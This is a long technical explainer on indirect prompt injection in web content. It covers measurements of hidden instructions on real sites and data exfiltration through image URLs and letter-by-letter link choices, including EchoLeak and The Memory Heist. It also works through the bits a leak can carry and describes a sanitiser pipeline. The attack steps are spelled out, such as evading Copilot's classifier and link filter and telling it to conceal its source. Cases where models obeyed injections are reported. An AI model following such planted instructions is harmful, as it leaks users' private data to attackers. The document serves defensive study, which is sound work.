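*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment with a home system of several agents. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price of a subscription (£52 a year), the price of a second bin (£40) and the collection days (Tuesday in the north of the district and Thursday in the south). The page also contained six instructions for AI readers, each in a different place.

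| Where the instruction was | What it is to an HTML parser | Visible to a person? | Reached the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Comment | No | No |
| Description of an image | Attribute | No | No |
| Block with its display switched off | Text node | No | Yes |
| White text on white | Text node | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element, also hidden from screen readers | Text node | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Text node | Yes | Yes |

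The extractor kept text nodes and ignored CSS, so four of the six instructions came through looking the same as the collection days. A tool that read the raw source would have received all six. A converter would probably have passed on five, since most keep image descriptions.

The six instructions were for the agent to write a file, run a command, create a task, email private settings to an outsider, start another agent and tell Saxton that the subscription was free. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could do most of these things. In all three runs, the agent gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

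The test shows clearly what the extractor let through, but it is much weaker evidence of what models will resist. It consisted of one page and three runs, and a request to run a command is conspicuous on a page about bins. Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals either, because the next page will have different wording.

### What researchers have found on real sites

Instructions to AI systems are rare on the web, and most are not attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The sites' own operators had written four-fifths of these, often to stop AI systems from copying their content or to expose bots. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections,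 of which 13 tried to extract secrets. These figures are minimums, because a search for known phrases misses other wordings and most other languages.

Attacks may be increasing. In April 2026, Google reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases, had Gemini sort the matches by intent and reviewed the results. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few pages or many. Most of the injections it found were pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away, and the few attempts at theft or destruction looked like experiments by individual site owners.

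One of Google's examples is a recursive injection on the live web. A site's author planted text to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends an endless stream of text. Google thinks the author wanted to waste the visitor's resources. Someone with worse intentions could use the same setup but put a payload on the second page.

Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. They found 2,281 hidden texts for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one per 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the hidden texts came from projects coordinating their own agents through hidden notes, which anyone who can comment could forge. The attackers had prepared, since more than half of the attacks targeted the maintainers' own agents and one in five named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields.

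In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani lists ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Four were in comments, four were hidden by CSS, one was in a metadata tag and one was in plain view. They include an order to send $5,000 through PayPal, a command to delete files and a request for a poem about corn. Sewani takes the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections. Sewani does not report testing whether any model obeyed the payloads.

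Unit 42's report describes a fake advertisement for military glasses with 24 separate injection attempts on one page, along with twelve other cases. The attacker wanted an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam, and had labelled the hiding methods layer by layer in the page's source code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-review system. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" rating doesn't mean anyone suffered damage.

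The two larger collections differ on how often injections are hidden. In Unit 42's data, visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of their injections as non-visible, half of them because they were in server headers. The companies and the academics collected different pages, which probably explains much of the gap, but the definition of "hidden" matters too. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text, so some of that text would be faint but still visible.

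Unlike the other companies, Zscaler tested two live campaigns on models. In the first, a site posed as documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rank higher in search results. Its JSON-LD contained a payment link and a claim that a $3 licence would fix a certain error, and off-screen text repeated the demand for payment. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

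The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so the hidden text may not fully explain the test results. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so there is no evidence that an agent had paid outside the test. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the site may ask for small sums to stay within agents' spending limits.

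The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site as the authoritative address. Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses to trust. None accepted the fake when the pages they received included the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page.

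These reports overlap, so adding up their cases would count some more than once. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the page with the $5,000 order, and a fake running-shoe shop in Unit 42's report belongs to the group of sites that Zscaler linked to the first campaign in its report.

### Have models outgrown hidden text?

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, an article for marketers, claims that models now treat commands in invisible text or comments as ordinary words. It cites defences that Google, Meta and Microsoft describe in their documentation, and one test by its author, Myriam Jessier. She gave ChatGPT and Perplexity a page with a hidden request to print "cabbage" five million times, and the request had no effect on their summaries. She says some software that reviews academic papers is an exception.

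Some larger measurements also suggest that a crude hidden order will usually fail against a current commercial model that only has to write a summary. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real pages and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of runs. Closed-source models followed it in 0.6% of their runs and explicitly pointed it out in a quarter of them.

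That doesn't show what happens to agents with tools or to systems built on weaker models. Four models paid in Zscaler's test. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports complete success with common HTML hiding techniques, though only against one unprotected summariser. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' runs, the model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

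Jessier's test also provides little evidence about carriers, because the carrier determines only whether the text reaches the model, while the payload's wording strongly affects what the model does next. A model that ignores the cabbage request has resisted a famous phrase and an absurd task. Chang and colleagues' agents usually obeyed when told to add a link to an outgoing email.

The format of a page also affects how often models follow injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' runs, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the raw response, headers included. The researchers attribute this to HTML showing that a sentence was in a hidden element, a clue that plain text removes. Long inputs also caused about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs to fail. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about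 1.4% and 0.3%, but small models failed most often and were also the easiest to fool, so the remaining runs aren't directly comparable with the plain-text runs. An extractor therefore removes some of the elements that carry injections, but makes any injection that gets through look like part of the article.

### Instructions in plain view

An attacker doesn't have to hide instructions if anyone who would object is unlikely to read the page closely. In one of Unit 42's cases, a sentence in the footer of an imitation betting site recommended the site as the only trusted source. The file-deleting command in Sewani's list was in an ordinary content box.

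Attackers can also put visible instructions in the reader comments under an article, without needing to control the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated this for the text that companies collect to train models. The researchers replaced real reader comments with short passages and ran the pages through Resiliparse, a common text extractor. About 72% of the passages survived, even though Resiliparse is designed to discard everything but the main content.

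Visible instructions to AI systems can also be legitimate. Unit 42 opens its report by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow certain links. While assessing sources for a search system, Saxton found that a software company's documentation included an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first, which is the same kind of request that begins a recursive injection.

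## How can following a link or displaying an image leak private data?

When a program requests a web address, the server receives that address and usually logs it. The address can include extra text. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address on the attacker's server with the user's home city at the end, the city appears in the log. The attacker then has the data, even if the server replies with a blank page. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outsider.

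OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the user may never notice such requests, because software often makes them in the background while it loads a picture or previews a link. Restricting a tool to reading doesn't help either. Fetching tools commonly use GET, the type of web request meant for reading a page. *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, argues that the name misleads people, since the path in a GET request carries information outwards.

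A request can leak private data in two ways. The model can write a new address that contains the data, or it can choose among addresses the attacker wrote, so that its choice reveals something about the data.

### Images whose addresses contain data

Chat programs usually render the markdown in a model's answer. If the answer includes an image, the user's browser requests it from the address given in the markdown as soon as it displays the answer. An attacker can therefore plant text that gets the model to end its answer with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains data from the conversation. Microsoft (2025) explains that the data can go in the path, in the parameters at the end or even in the server's name, and is often encoded. The user sees at most a broken image. The attack works even if the model has no tools, as long as its context window contains private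 data and the browser loads the image.

If the model writes a clickable link instead, the data leaves only when the user clicks it. Researchers call the image version a zero-click attack and the link version a one-click attack. But messaging apps can turn a one-click attack into a zero-click attack. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that apps such as Slack and Telegram load a link's address to show a preview, so the data leaves as soon as the agent posts the message. OpenClaw on Telegram allows this by default.

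Rehberger reported the image attack to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. That May, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that it generally didn't load outside images. OpenAI added a first check in December but left it out of some places, including its macOS and iOS apps. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says dozens of AI products have since had the same weakness.

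### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email alongside confidential documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, showed that an attacker could steal data this way with a single email. The team named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

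Copilot's search first had to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote a long email with a section for each of several office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. If the retrieval system split the email into passages, each passage would match a different group of questions. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in its test Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked about various topics. Chang and colleagues later got a text retrieved by optimising it for one question.

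The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injections. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.

The instructions got Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its context window and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's filter for removing outside links from its answers recognised only the usual markdown syntax, in which the address comes directly after the link's label. It missed reference-style links and images, whose addresses are in separate definitions.

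Copilot's answer now contained an image from the attacker's server, but the browser still blocked it. The Copilot page had a content security policy, which lists the hosts (the servers named in web addresses) that the page may load things from. The attacker's host wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft hosts were, including those of SharePoint and Teams.

According to Ravia, the browser wouldn't have followed a redirect from an approved host. Aim Labs therefore needed an approved host that would request the attacker's address itself. It found one in SharePoint, but the user would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams did not require this, so the final image address pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it. The browser sent a request to Teams, and Teams sent one to the attacker.

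The email also asked its supposed reader not to mention it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't name it as a source to the employee, who had only asked an ordinary work question.

### Why Copilot's defences failed

The classifier had to recognise hostile instructions in any wording, and Ravia says that good training data for this is scarce. The link filter's task was easier because markdown has a limited number of ways to write a link, but Microsoft had missed one. The content security policy worked as designed, since the browser contacted only an approved host, but its designers had not allowed for an approved host that would forward the request to anyone.

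Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack outside the research, and that Copilot now strips reference-style links and images from external content. This removes the attacker's template from the email. But Copilot wrote the markdown for the image that leaked the data, and a model could write similar markdown from a plain-language description, so its answers need checking too.

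A month after the disclosure, Microsoft said that it assumes some injections will succeed and tries to block the ways data could leave. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, to probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft says it deterministically blocked the markdown image technique that Rehberger reported, and that it looks for variants of every reported attack. EchoLeak was such a variant, with a different syntax and an approved host, so a deterministic defence covers only the routes that its developers thought of.

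Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which an attacker could use prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Rehberger's 2023 reports make that doubtful, since ChatGPT and Bing Chat were also products with real users. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend: earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or could take only very restricted data, and EchoLeak had neither limitation.

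EchoLeak needed one ordinary search of the employee's mailbox, and the browser made the request that leaked the data. A limit on how many links an agent may follow therefore wouldn't have prevented it. The attack was not a recursive injection, because the attacker's server sent nothing back for Copilot to read.

### Blocking images and removing links

The simplest remedy is not to load external images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) explains that Gemini's markdown sanitiser doesn't display such images in answers, which makes an attack like EchoLeak impossible there. Google also checks links against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious links with a notice.

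A list of dangerous sites can't include a site that an attacker has just set up. The security company Checkmarx reported this gap to Google in October 2025, after finding that Gemini would still show a clickable link with private data in its address (*Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*). Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix and not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx accepts this answer but says users should know about the risk.

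Checkmarx also got Microsoft's Copilot Chat to leak a secret key from a developer's workspace through an image. Microsoft decided that this wasn't a vulnerability, saying that the attack required several unusual steps by the user, didn't work reliably and came with warnings. The companies partly disagreed about who should decide what to trust in a workspace, which filtering markdown wouldn't resolve.

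A protection in one part of a product doesn't necessarily cover the others. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that an injection could make Gemini use its browsing tool to request an address containing the user's saved information and location. The protections against markdown images didn't apply because there was no image. A researcher found that Antigravity, Google's coding program, would display external images that leaked data. Google called this intended behaviour, according to the report quoted in *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, from Willison's blog.

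A program can also leak data through the way it displays HTML while an answer is still arriving. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* mentions a 2026 flaw, SearchLeak, that exploited this. The post argues that developers should put the main barrier at the outgoing request, because there are far fewer ways to send a request than to phrase an injection.

### Approved hosts

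Blocking all outside images also blocks harmless ones, so some developers use an allowlist, a list of approved hosts, as Microsoft did for Copilot. Every host on the list must then be unable to pass data to an outsider. The Teams service in EchoLeak did not meet this requirement because it fetched other addresses on request. OpenAI warns about redirects, in which a link to a trusted site immediately sends the visitor to another one. Software that checks only the first address would miss the redirect.

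A host can also change owners. Salesforce's Agentforce, a system of agents for sales teams, could load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain, then submitted a sales enquiry through a web form with instructions for the agent in it. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it put customers' email addresses into an image URL on that domain. Salesforce corrected its list of allowed domains and added a rule that stops its agents from producing links to untrusted sites.

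Antigravity's browser tool had an allowlist, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a page disguised as a programming guide. Gemini followed them, collecting secret keys from the user's project and sending them to a webhook.site address, which the allowlist permitted.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It keeps an index of addresses that its crawler has found on the public web, and the crawler has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, it probably doesn't contain one user's private data, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT has to look elsewhere or warn the user. The check catches addresses that the model has invented, including those that point to a reputable site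 but contain the attacker's address.

But an attacker can still have the model choose between addresses that are already public. Embrace The Red points out that a moderately large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, enough to give every letter and digit its own page. An attacker could then use an indirect injection to tell the model which page stands for which character. OpenAI's paper on the check also acknowledges this.

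### The Memory Heist

Anthropic had also tried to stop Claude from leaking data through addresses it made up. When Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers in September 2025, its documentation said Claude could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's message, a search result or a page Claude had fetched. Willison tried the same tool in the Claude app and found that it would not fetch addresses Claude had put together itself.

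ChatGPT had a weakness of the kind this rule doesn't prevent. Radware's ZombieAgent attack planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory and also gave it a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus a symbol for spaces. ChatGPT then spelled out private data by opening these addresses one at a time. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT could open, with an exception for addresses in a well-known public index.

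On 9 July 2026, Ayush Paul published a similar attack on Claude, called The Memory Heist. It targeted the ordinary chat app, which had a memory of the user's past conversations and could read web pages. Willison (2026) describes how the attack worked in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*.

Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Its server checked the label that each visiting program sends to identify itself and showed the hostile page only to visitors labelled as Claude.

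The hostile page claimed that the site had protection against abuse and that an AI assistant had to authenticate itself by giving its user's name. It also claimed that, because Claude's fetch tool had limitations, Claude would have to find the user's profile by going through the site letter by letter. Below this was an alphabetical list with one link per letter.

Claude opened the link for the first letter of the name, and the server recorded the request. The next page had another set of links, and Claude opened the one for the second letter, and so on. Claude only fetched addresses it had found on pages it had already fetched, so it never broke the rule. Paul got the user's name, home city and employer this way, just by reading the server's log.

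According to Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026), the user saw a routine request and a harmless summary of the coffee shop's site. Tencent also built a local version of the attack to target secret keys, using 37 characters (the letters, the digits and a hyphen) instead of 26. The agent in that test had typical security weaknesses, so the test shows how an attacker might adapt the method but isn't a second test of Claude.

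The Memory Heist is a recursive injection because each page led Claude to request another of the attacker's pages, which contained the instructions or links for the next step. In the chains built by Greshake and colleagues and by veganmosfet, the attacker wanted the agent to read the next page. In Paul's attack, Claude's requests carried the data, so each page needed only enough text to keep Claude requesting more pages.

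Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally and paid him no bounty. Anthropic has since stopped the fetch tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Willison gives no success rate, so it isn't clear how often the story would have worked on Claude.

### How much a choice can reveal

Suppose that a page offers b links and the agent makes N choices from it, one after another. There are bᴺ possible sequences of choices. The server sees which sequence the agent picked, so it can learn at most

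log₂(bᴺ) = N · log₂(b) bits.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One choice among 26 links reveals up to log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, and ten choices reveal up to 47 bits, which is enough to tell about 140 trillion ten-letter strings apart. (If the agent may also stop early, the attacker learns from that too, but with these numbers it adds less than a tenth of a bit.)

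The formula gives the maximum an attacker can learn. The attacker learns less if the agent chooses a wrong letter or gives up halfway. But the attacker may not need the maximum, because someone who has received "Birmingh" can guess the rest.

The attacker decides how many links to offer. If a page has a link for each of the 26³ = 17,576 three-letter combinations, the attacker can learn three letters of private data from a single fetch.

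| Links offered, b | Most bits per choice | Letters per choice | Choices to spell a ten-letter name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | Less than one | 50 (five per letter) |
| 26 | 4.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 676 | 9.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 17,576 | 14.1 | 3 | 4 |

At 30 characters per link, the longest of these lists would take up over half a million characters, and a fetching tool might cut it short. But a link can stand for a whole answer instead of letters. If the attacker only wants to know where the user lives, a list with one link for each of the thousand largest cities will often reveal it in one choice. Embrace The Red similarly suggests that an attacker could build a vocabulary from thousands of addresses.

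A secret key is harder to leak, because nobody can guess the missing characters. With Tencent's 37 characters, each choice reveals up to 5.2 bits, so a random 40-character key takes 40 choices. A page with all 1,369 pairs of characters would reduce that to 20.

An address that the model writes itself can carry far more data. With 200 characters drawn from the same 37, it can send about 1,040 bits in one request. A rule against invented addresses therefore makes the attack much slower, but the addresses it still allows can leak a name, a city and an employer.

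### Why a hop limit does not stop the leak

On Paul's site, each letter led to a new page with new links. Spelling a ten-letter name would take the agent ten hops from the first page, and a hop limit of one would stop it after one letter.

The attacker can avoid this by putting everything on one list. Say the user types the coffee shop's address, which makes that page the root. The root has 26 links, one for each letter, and each leads to a page one hop away. The agent opens the page for the first letter of the private data, then goes back to the list and opens the page for the second. It doesn't have to reload the list, which is still in its context window. After ten letters, the agent has never been more than one hop from the root.

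The hop limit caps distance from the starting page, but the leak depends on the number of choices, N, and the number of links to choose from each time, b. A call budget caps N. If the budget allows five choices, the attacker gets at most 23.5 bits from a list of 26 links, or 70.5 bits from a list of 17,576. That is still enough to encode many names, and the attacker may get another chance in the next session.

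Embrace The Red suggests that the software could also prevent the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or keep a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second visit doesn't reach the server. The agent then couldn't spell "Anna" with one link per letter, because the name repeats letters. But the theoretical maximum only falls from 47 bits to about 44, since there are still 26 × 25 × … × 17 ways to choose ten different links from 26, in order. The attacker could also avoid repeats by offering a separate set of 26 links for each of the ten positions in the name, or 260 links in total. The server could then put the letters in order even if the requests arrived out of sequence. The restriction matters more when combined with OpenAI's index, because the attacker then needs 260 pages that the crawler has already seen.

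An agent that is forbidden to follow links from fetched pages can still read the attacker's list, but it can't request anything on it, so it has no choices however long the list is. This is why Anthropic's change closes this channel. The change also blocks the simplest recursive injection, in which page A gives the address of page B, but it blocks all the legitimate links that an agent might want to follow too.

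### Other ways for data to leave

An agent that can't follow links may still be able to open search results, which can include an attacker's pages. An attacker could publish 26 pages, each containing a different made-up word, and plant text telling the agent to search for the word that stands for the first letter of the user's name and open the result. The server would record which page the agent opened. The formula would apply as before, with b as the number of pages the attacker can get into the results. This attack is inferred from how the rule works, and Willison's account doesn't include a demonstration. It would also require a search engine to index all the pages and return the right one.

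Search terms can also contain private data. They normally go to the search provider, not the attacker, but a user who has told an assistant about an illness may not want it mentioned in the provider's logs either. If the attacker runs the search tool, or the agent uses the search box on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the terms.

Letting a fetch tool open any address that appears in the user's message is unsafe in some applications. Willison noted in September 2025 that developers often paste outside text, such as an email, into the part of the prompt reserved for the user. If an attacker wrote that text, the tool treats the addresses in it as if the user had typed them.

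Even a single permitted address can leak one bit, because the agent can either request it or not. That bit could reveal, for example, whether a company's files mention a planned merger. Microsoft lists this as a covert channel, a way to send information through something that isn't meant to carry it.

Agents with other tools may leak data without requesting an attacker's address. Microsoft cites an application that can write to public GitHub repositories. Willison describes a proof of concept by Cato Networks for Atlassian's workplace software, in which a stranger submits a support ticket containing malicious instructions. An employee has an AI tool process the ticket, and the tool posts internal data in a reply that the stranger can read.

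## How is retrieved text sanitised before a model reads it?

A sanitiser tries to give the model roughly the text that a person would see, so that an attacker gains nothing by hiding a payload. It has to run before the model reads the text. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents with tools, points out that a later check can block a harmful action but still leaves the agent following the attacker's instructions instead of doing the user's task.

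The sanitiser should edit a copy of the text. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for coding agents, cleans only the text sent to the model and leaves the project's files unchanged. If an agent cleaned a file and then saved it, everyone else working on the project would lose the file's comments.

Some companies already run sanitisers in their products. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) turned one on by default in its MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tools. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a similar one for the company's MCP server. Both are short lists of filters, while the pipeline below is longer and combines measures from several designs.

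### The steps

```
sanitise(bytes, source):
    text = decode(bytes)                                     (1)
    tree = parse(text)                                       (2)
    delete what a reader would not see                       (3)
    delete comments, scripts, metadata, unused definitions   (4)
    keep, label or delete image descriptions and link titles (5)
    for each piece of text in the tree:
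        normalise Unicode and delete invisible characters    (6)
        neutralise imitation role labels and code fences     (7)
    output = write the tree out as new markdown              (8)
    return a marked block with the source and the output     (9)
```

1. The sanitiser decodes the page's bytes into characters. It also decodes anything that the format defines as encoded, such as the body of some emails. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, a vendor's guide, advises against decoding every string that looks encoded, because this produces noise. Decoding removes nothing, but a wrong guess about the encoding garbles accented letters.

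2. A parser turns the text into a tree that records which words belong to which heading, link or comment. Markdown can contain HTML, so a markdown file needs a parser that handles both. The parser also replaces character references, which are codes such as `&amp;` for an ampersand. A badly formed page may lose some of its layout.

3. The sanitiser deletes text that the page's styling hides. A simple version checks only the styles written inside each tag, while a thorough one needs a browser to work out the final appearance. This step can delete useful text, because developers deliberately move some labels off the screen for people who use screen readers. Answers in a collapsed list of questions are also at risk.

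4. Comments, scripts, metadata and unused link definitions go next. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, HTML comments, JavaScript comments and metadata tags held about 12% of the injections that were not in server headers. Ordinary `div` elements held 38%, and this step leaves those alone. It can also remove publication dates and product prices. On GitHub nearly everything it deletes is harmless: Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments, and almost none of it was for AI agents. Comments in program code are more valuable, since they often explain why the code works as it does.

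5. Image descriptions and link titles need a decision, because either can hold a payload. Deleting a description may remove the only statement of what a chart shows. A compromise is to keep short descriptions and label them as descriptions. GitHub's filter allows descriptions and titles on HTML images, according to a copy of its code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Zscaler's replaces a markdown image with its description and drops the address.

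6. Next, the sanitiser normalises Unicode, which means giving equivalent characters a single form, and deletes invisible characters. The stronger kinds of normalisation change meaning, for example by turning 10² into 102. Some invisible characters are also necessary. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside words, and the zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one family. GitHub's filter deletes the non-joiner but keeps the joiner, and Zscaler's deletes both.

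7. Role labels and code fences get separate treatment. An attacker can write a line that imitates the label of a developer's message, which the sanitiser can delete or mark as a quotation. A code fence is a line of three or more backticks that opens or closes a block of code. Words after the opening backticks normally name the programming language, and readers don't see them. GitHub's filter keeps them only if they form a single word of at most 48 characters, made of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Marking role labels can damage interviews and play scripts, where a speaker's name and a colon begin each line.

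8. The sanitiser then writes new markdown from the tree. It puts a backslash before any punctuation that a program could mistake for formatting. GitHub's *Markdown*, a set of instructions based on CommonMark, notes that backslashes don't work this way inside code, so code needs separate handling. Complicated tables may come out flattened.

9. Finally, the sanitiser puts the text in a marked block that names its source. The developer's instructions, outside the block, tell the model to treat the contents as data. The sanitiser must also delete any copy of the closing marker from the text, or the attacker could end the block early. This step removes nothing else.

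If a RAG system sanitises documents before indexing them, searches can no longer match the deleted words. Guo and Wei warn that this may lower recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds.

### A kettle review before and after

In this sample, `{order 1}` to `{order 6}` stand for an attacker's instructions, `{zero-width}` for an invisible character and `{role label}` for a fake developer label.

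```
# Descaling the K2

<!-- {order 1} -->

Boil &frac12; litre of vin{zero-width}egar and rinse twice.
<span style="display:none">{order 2}</span>

![Lid open, showing the heating plate](lid.jpg)

[Full test results](results.html "{order 3}")

{role label} {order 4}

{order 5}

[spare]: notes.html "{order 6}"
```

Suppose that the developer has chosen to keep image descriptions and delete link titles. The model then receives this text:

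```
[Start of retrieved text 7f3a, from kettle-reviews.example]

# Descaling the K2

Boil ½ litre of vinegar and rinse twice.

Image description: Lid open, showing the heating plate

[Full test results](results.html)

Quoted from the page: {role label} {order 4}

{order 5}

[End of retrieved text 7f3a]
```

Sanitising has removed four orders. Step 3 removed order 2. Step 4 removed order 1 along with the comment containing it, and order 6 along with its link definition, which nothing else on the page used. Step 5 removed order 3. Order 4 remains, but it now looks like a quotation.

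Order 5 was an ordinary visible sentence, so no step changed it. If it asks AI systems to open the test results before answering, the model receives both the request and the address, which is enough for a recursive injection at this stage. The same pipeline would process the next page and again leave any visible instruction in place.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The sanitiser has to identify hidden text before it removes the styling. Zscaler's filter strips every HTML tag and comment but keeps the printable text. A paragraph with its display switched off loses the tag that hid it, and the payload reaches the model as ordinary text. The models Khodayari and colleagues tested followed injections more often in plain text than in HTML, so such a filter may make hidden payloads more effective.

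Decoding has to come before filtering. If a page contains a role label with one letter written as a character reference, a filter that searches for role labels will miss it, and any later step that decodes the reference will restore the label. Arcjet describes the same mistake with Unicode, where software normalises text after checking it and so has checked only the disguised version.

Deleting invisible characters can also join the text around them into something an earlier filter was meant to catch. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* recommends removing Unicode tag characters before processing any input, and GitHub's filter deletes invisible characters first. The pipeline above can leave this deletion until step 6, because the parser has already identified the tags, and step 8 adds a backslash to anything that now looks like one.

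Converting HTML to markdown can also create an image that the web page never had. A browser displays the text `![words](address)` in an HTML page as written, but in markdown it is an image. If the converter copies those characters unchanged and the agent repeats them in its answer, the user's browser may request the address, as in the leaks described earlier. The backslashes in step 8 prevent this. As a further check, the sanitiser can parse its own output and compare it with the tree. *CodeSentinel* does something similar with program code, parsing the edited version and rejecting edits that break the syntax.

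A proposed fix to GitHub's filter made a safe order of steps unsafe. The filter treated angle brackets in code as HTML tags, so an agent reading `mut_raw_ptr<int>` received only `mut_raw_ptr`. *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code* (Blackwell, 2026) proposed replacing the brackets in code with placeholders, running the HTML filter and then restoring the brackets. But a reviewer noticed that an attacker could type the placeholders outside any code. They would pass through the HTML filter, and the last step would turn them into the brackets of a working script tag.

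The placeholders contained the null character, which normal text doesn't use. Blackwell fixed the problem by deleting null characters as the first step. CommonMark requires programs to replace that character when they read markdown, so a full markdown parser would have prevented the problem.

### Why a tree is safer than pattern matching

Blackwell's repair was necessary because the filter looked for HTML tags throughout the markdown source without first identifying the code. Pattern matching often has this weakness. For example, a tutorial might show an HTML comment inside a code block. GitHub displays that comment, so Nakibly and Babo's detector never counts it as hidden, but a simple search for the characters that open and close a comment would delete it.

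Patterns also miss variants. *fix(security): neutralize delimiter injection bypasses* (gustavomenani, 2026) describes a project with one function to detect imitation role markers and another to neutralise them. The detector recognised the markers, but the neutralising function missed some if the attacker added spaces or used the closing form. Deleting a match can also create a new one by joining the text on either side of it.

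The parser labels each comment in the tree, and the sanitiser deletes everything with that label, so it doesn't need a pattern for every way to write a comment. If the parser misreads something as ordinary text, step 8 writes it out with backslashes, so it can't become formatting later.

A tree helps only with things the format defines. HTML has comments and images, but neither HTML nor markdown has an element for "a line made to look like it came from the developer". Step 7 still needs patterns to find those lines, and an attacker can look for wordings the patterns don't cover.

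### Which text needs sanitising

In an indirect injection, the payload arrives through a tool rather than in the user's message. Zscaler's sanitiser runs on all text in every tool result, including text inside nested lists, to a depth of 32 levels. According to its documentation, this is because administrators can edit fields such as a rule's description or a location's name, and Zscaler's underlying services return these fields word for word, including any hidden text that an attacker or a careless administrator has put there. The sanitiser leaves field names unchanged because other programs rely on them.

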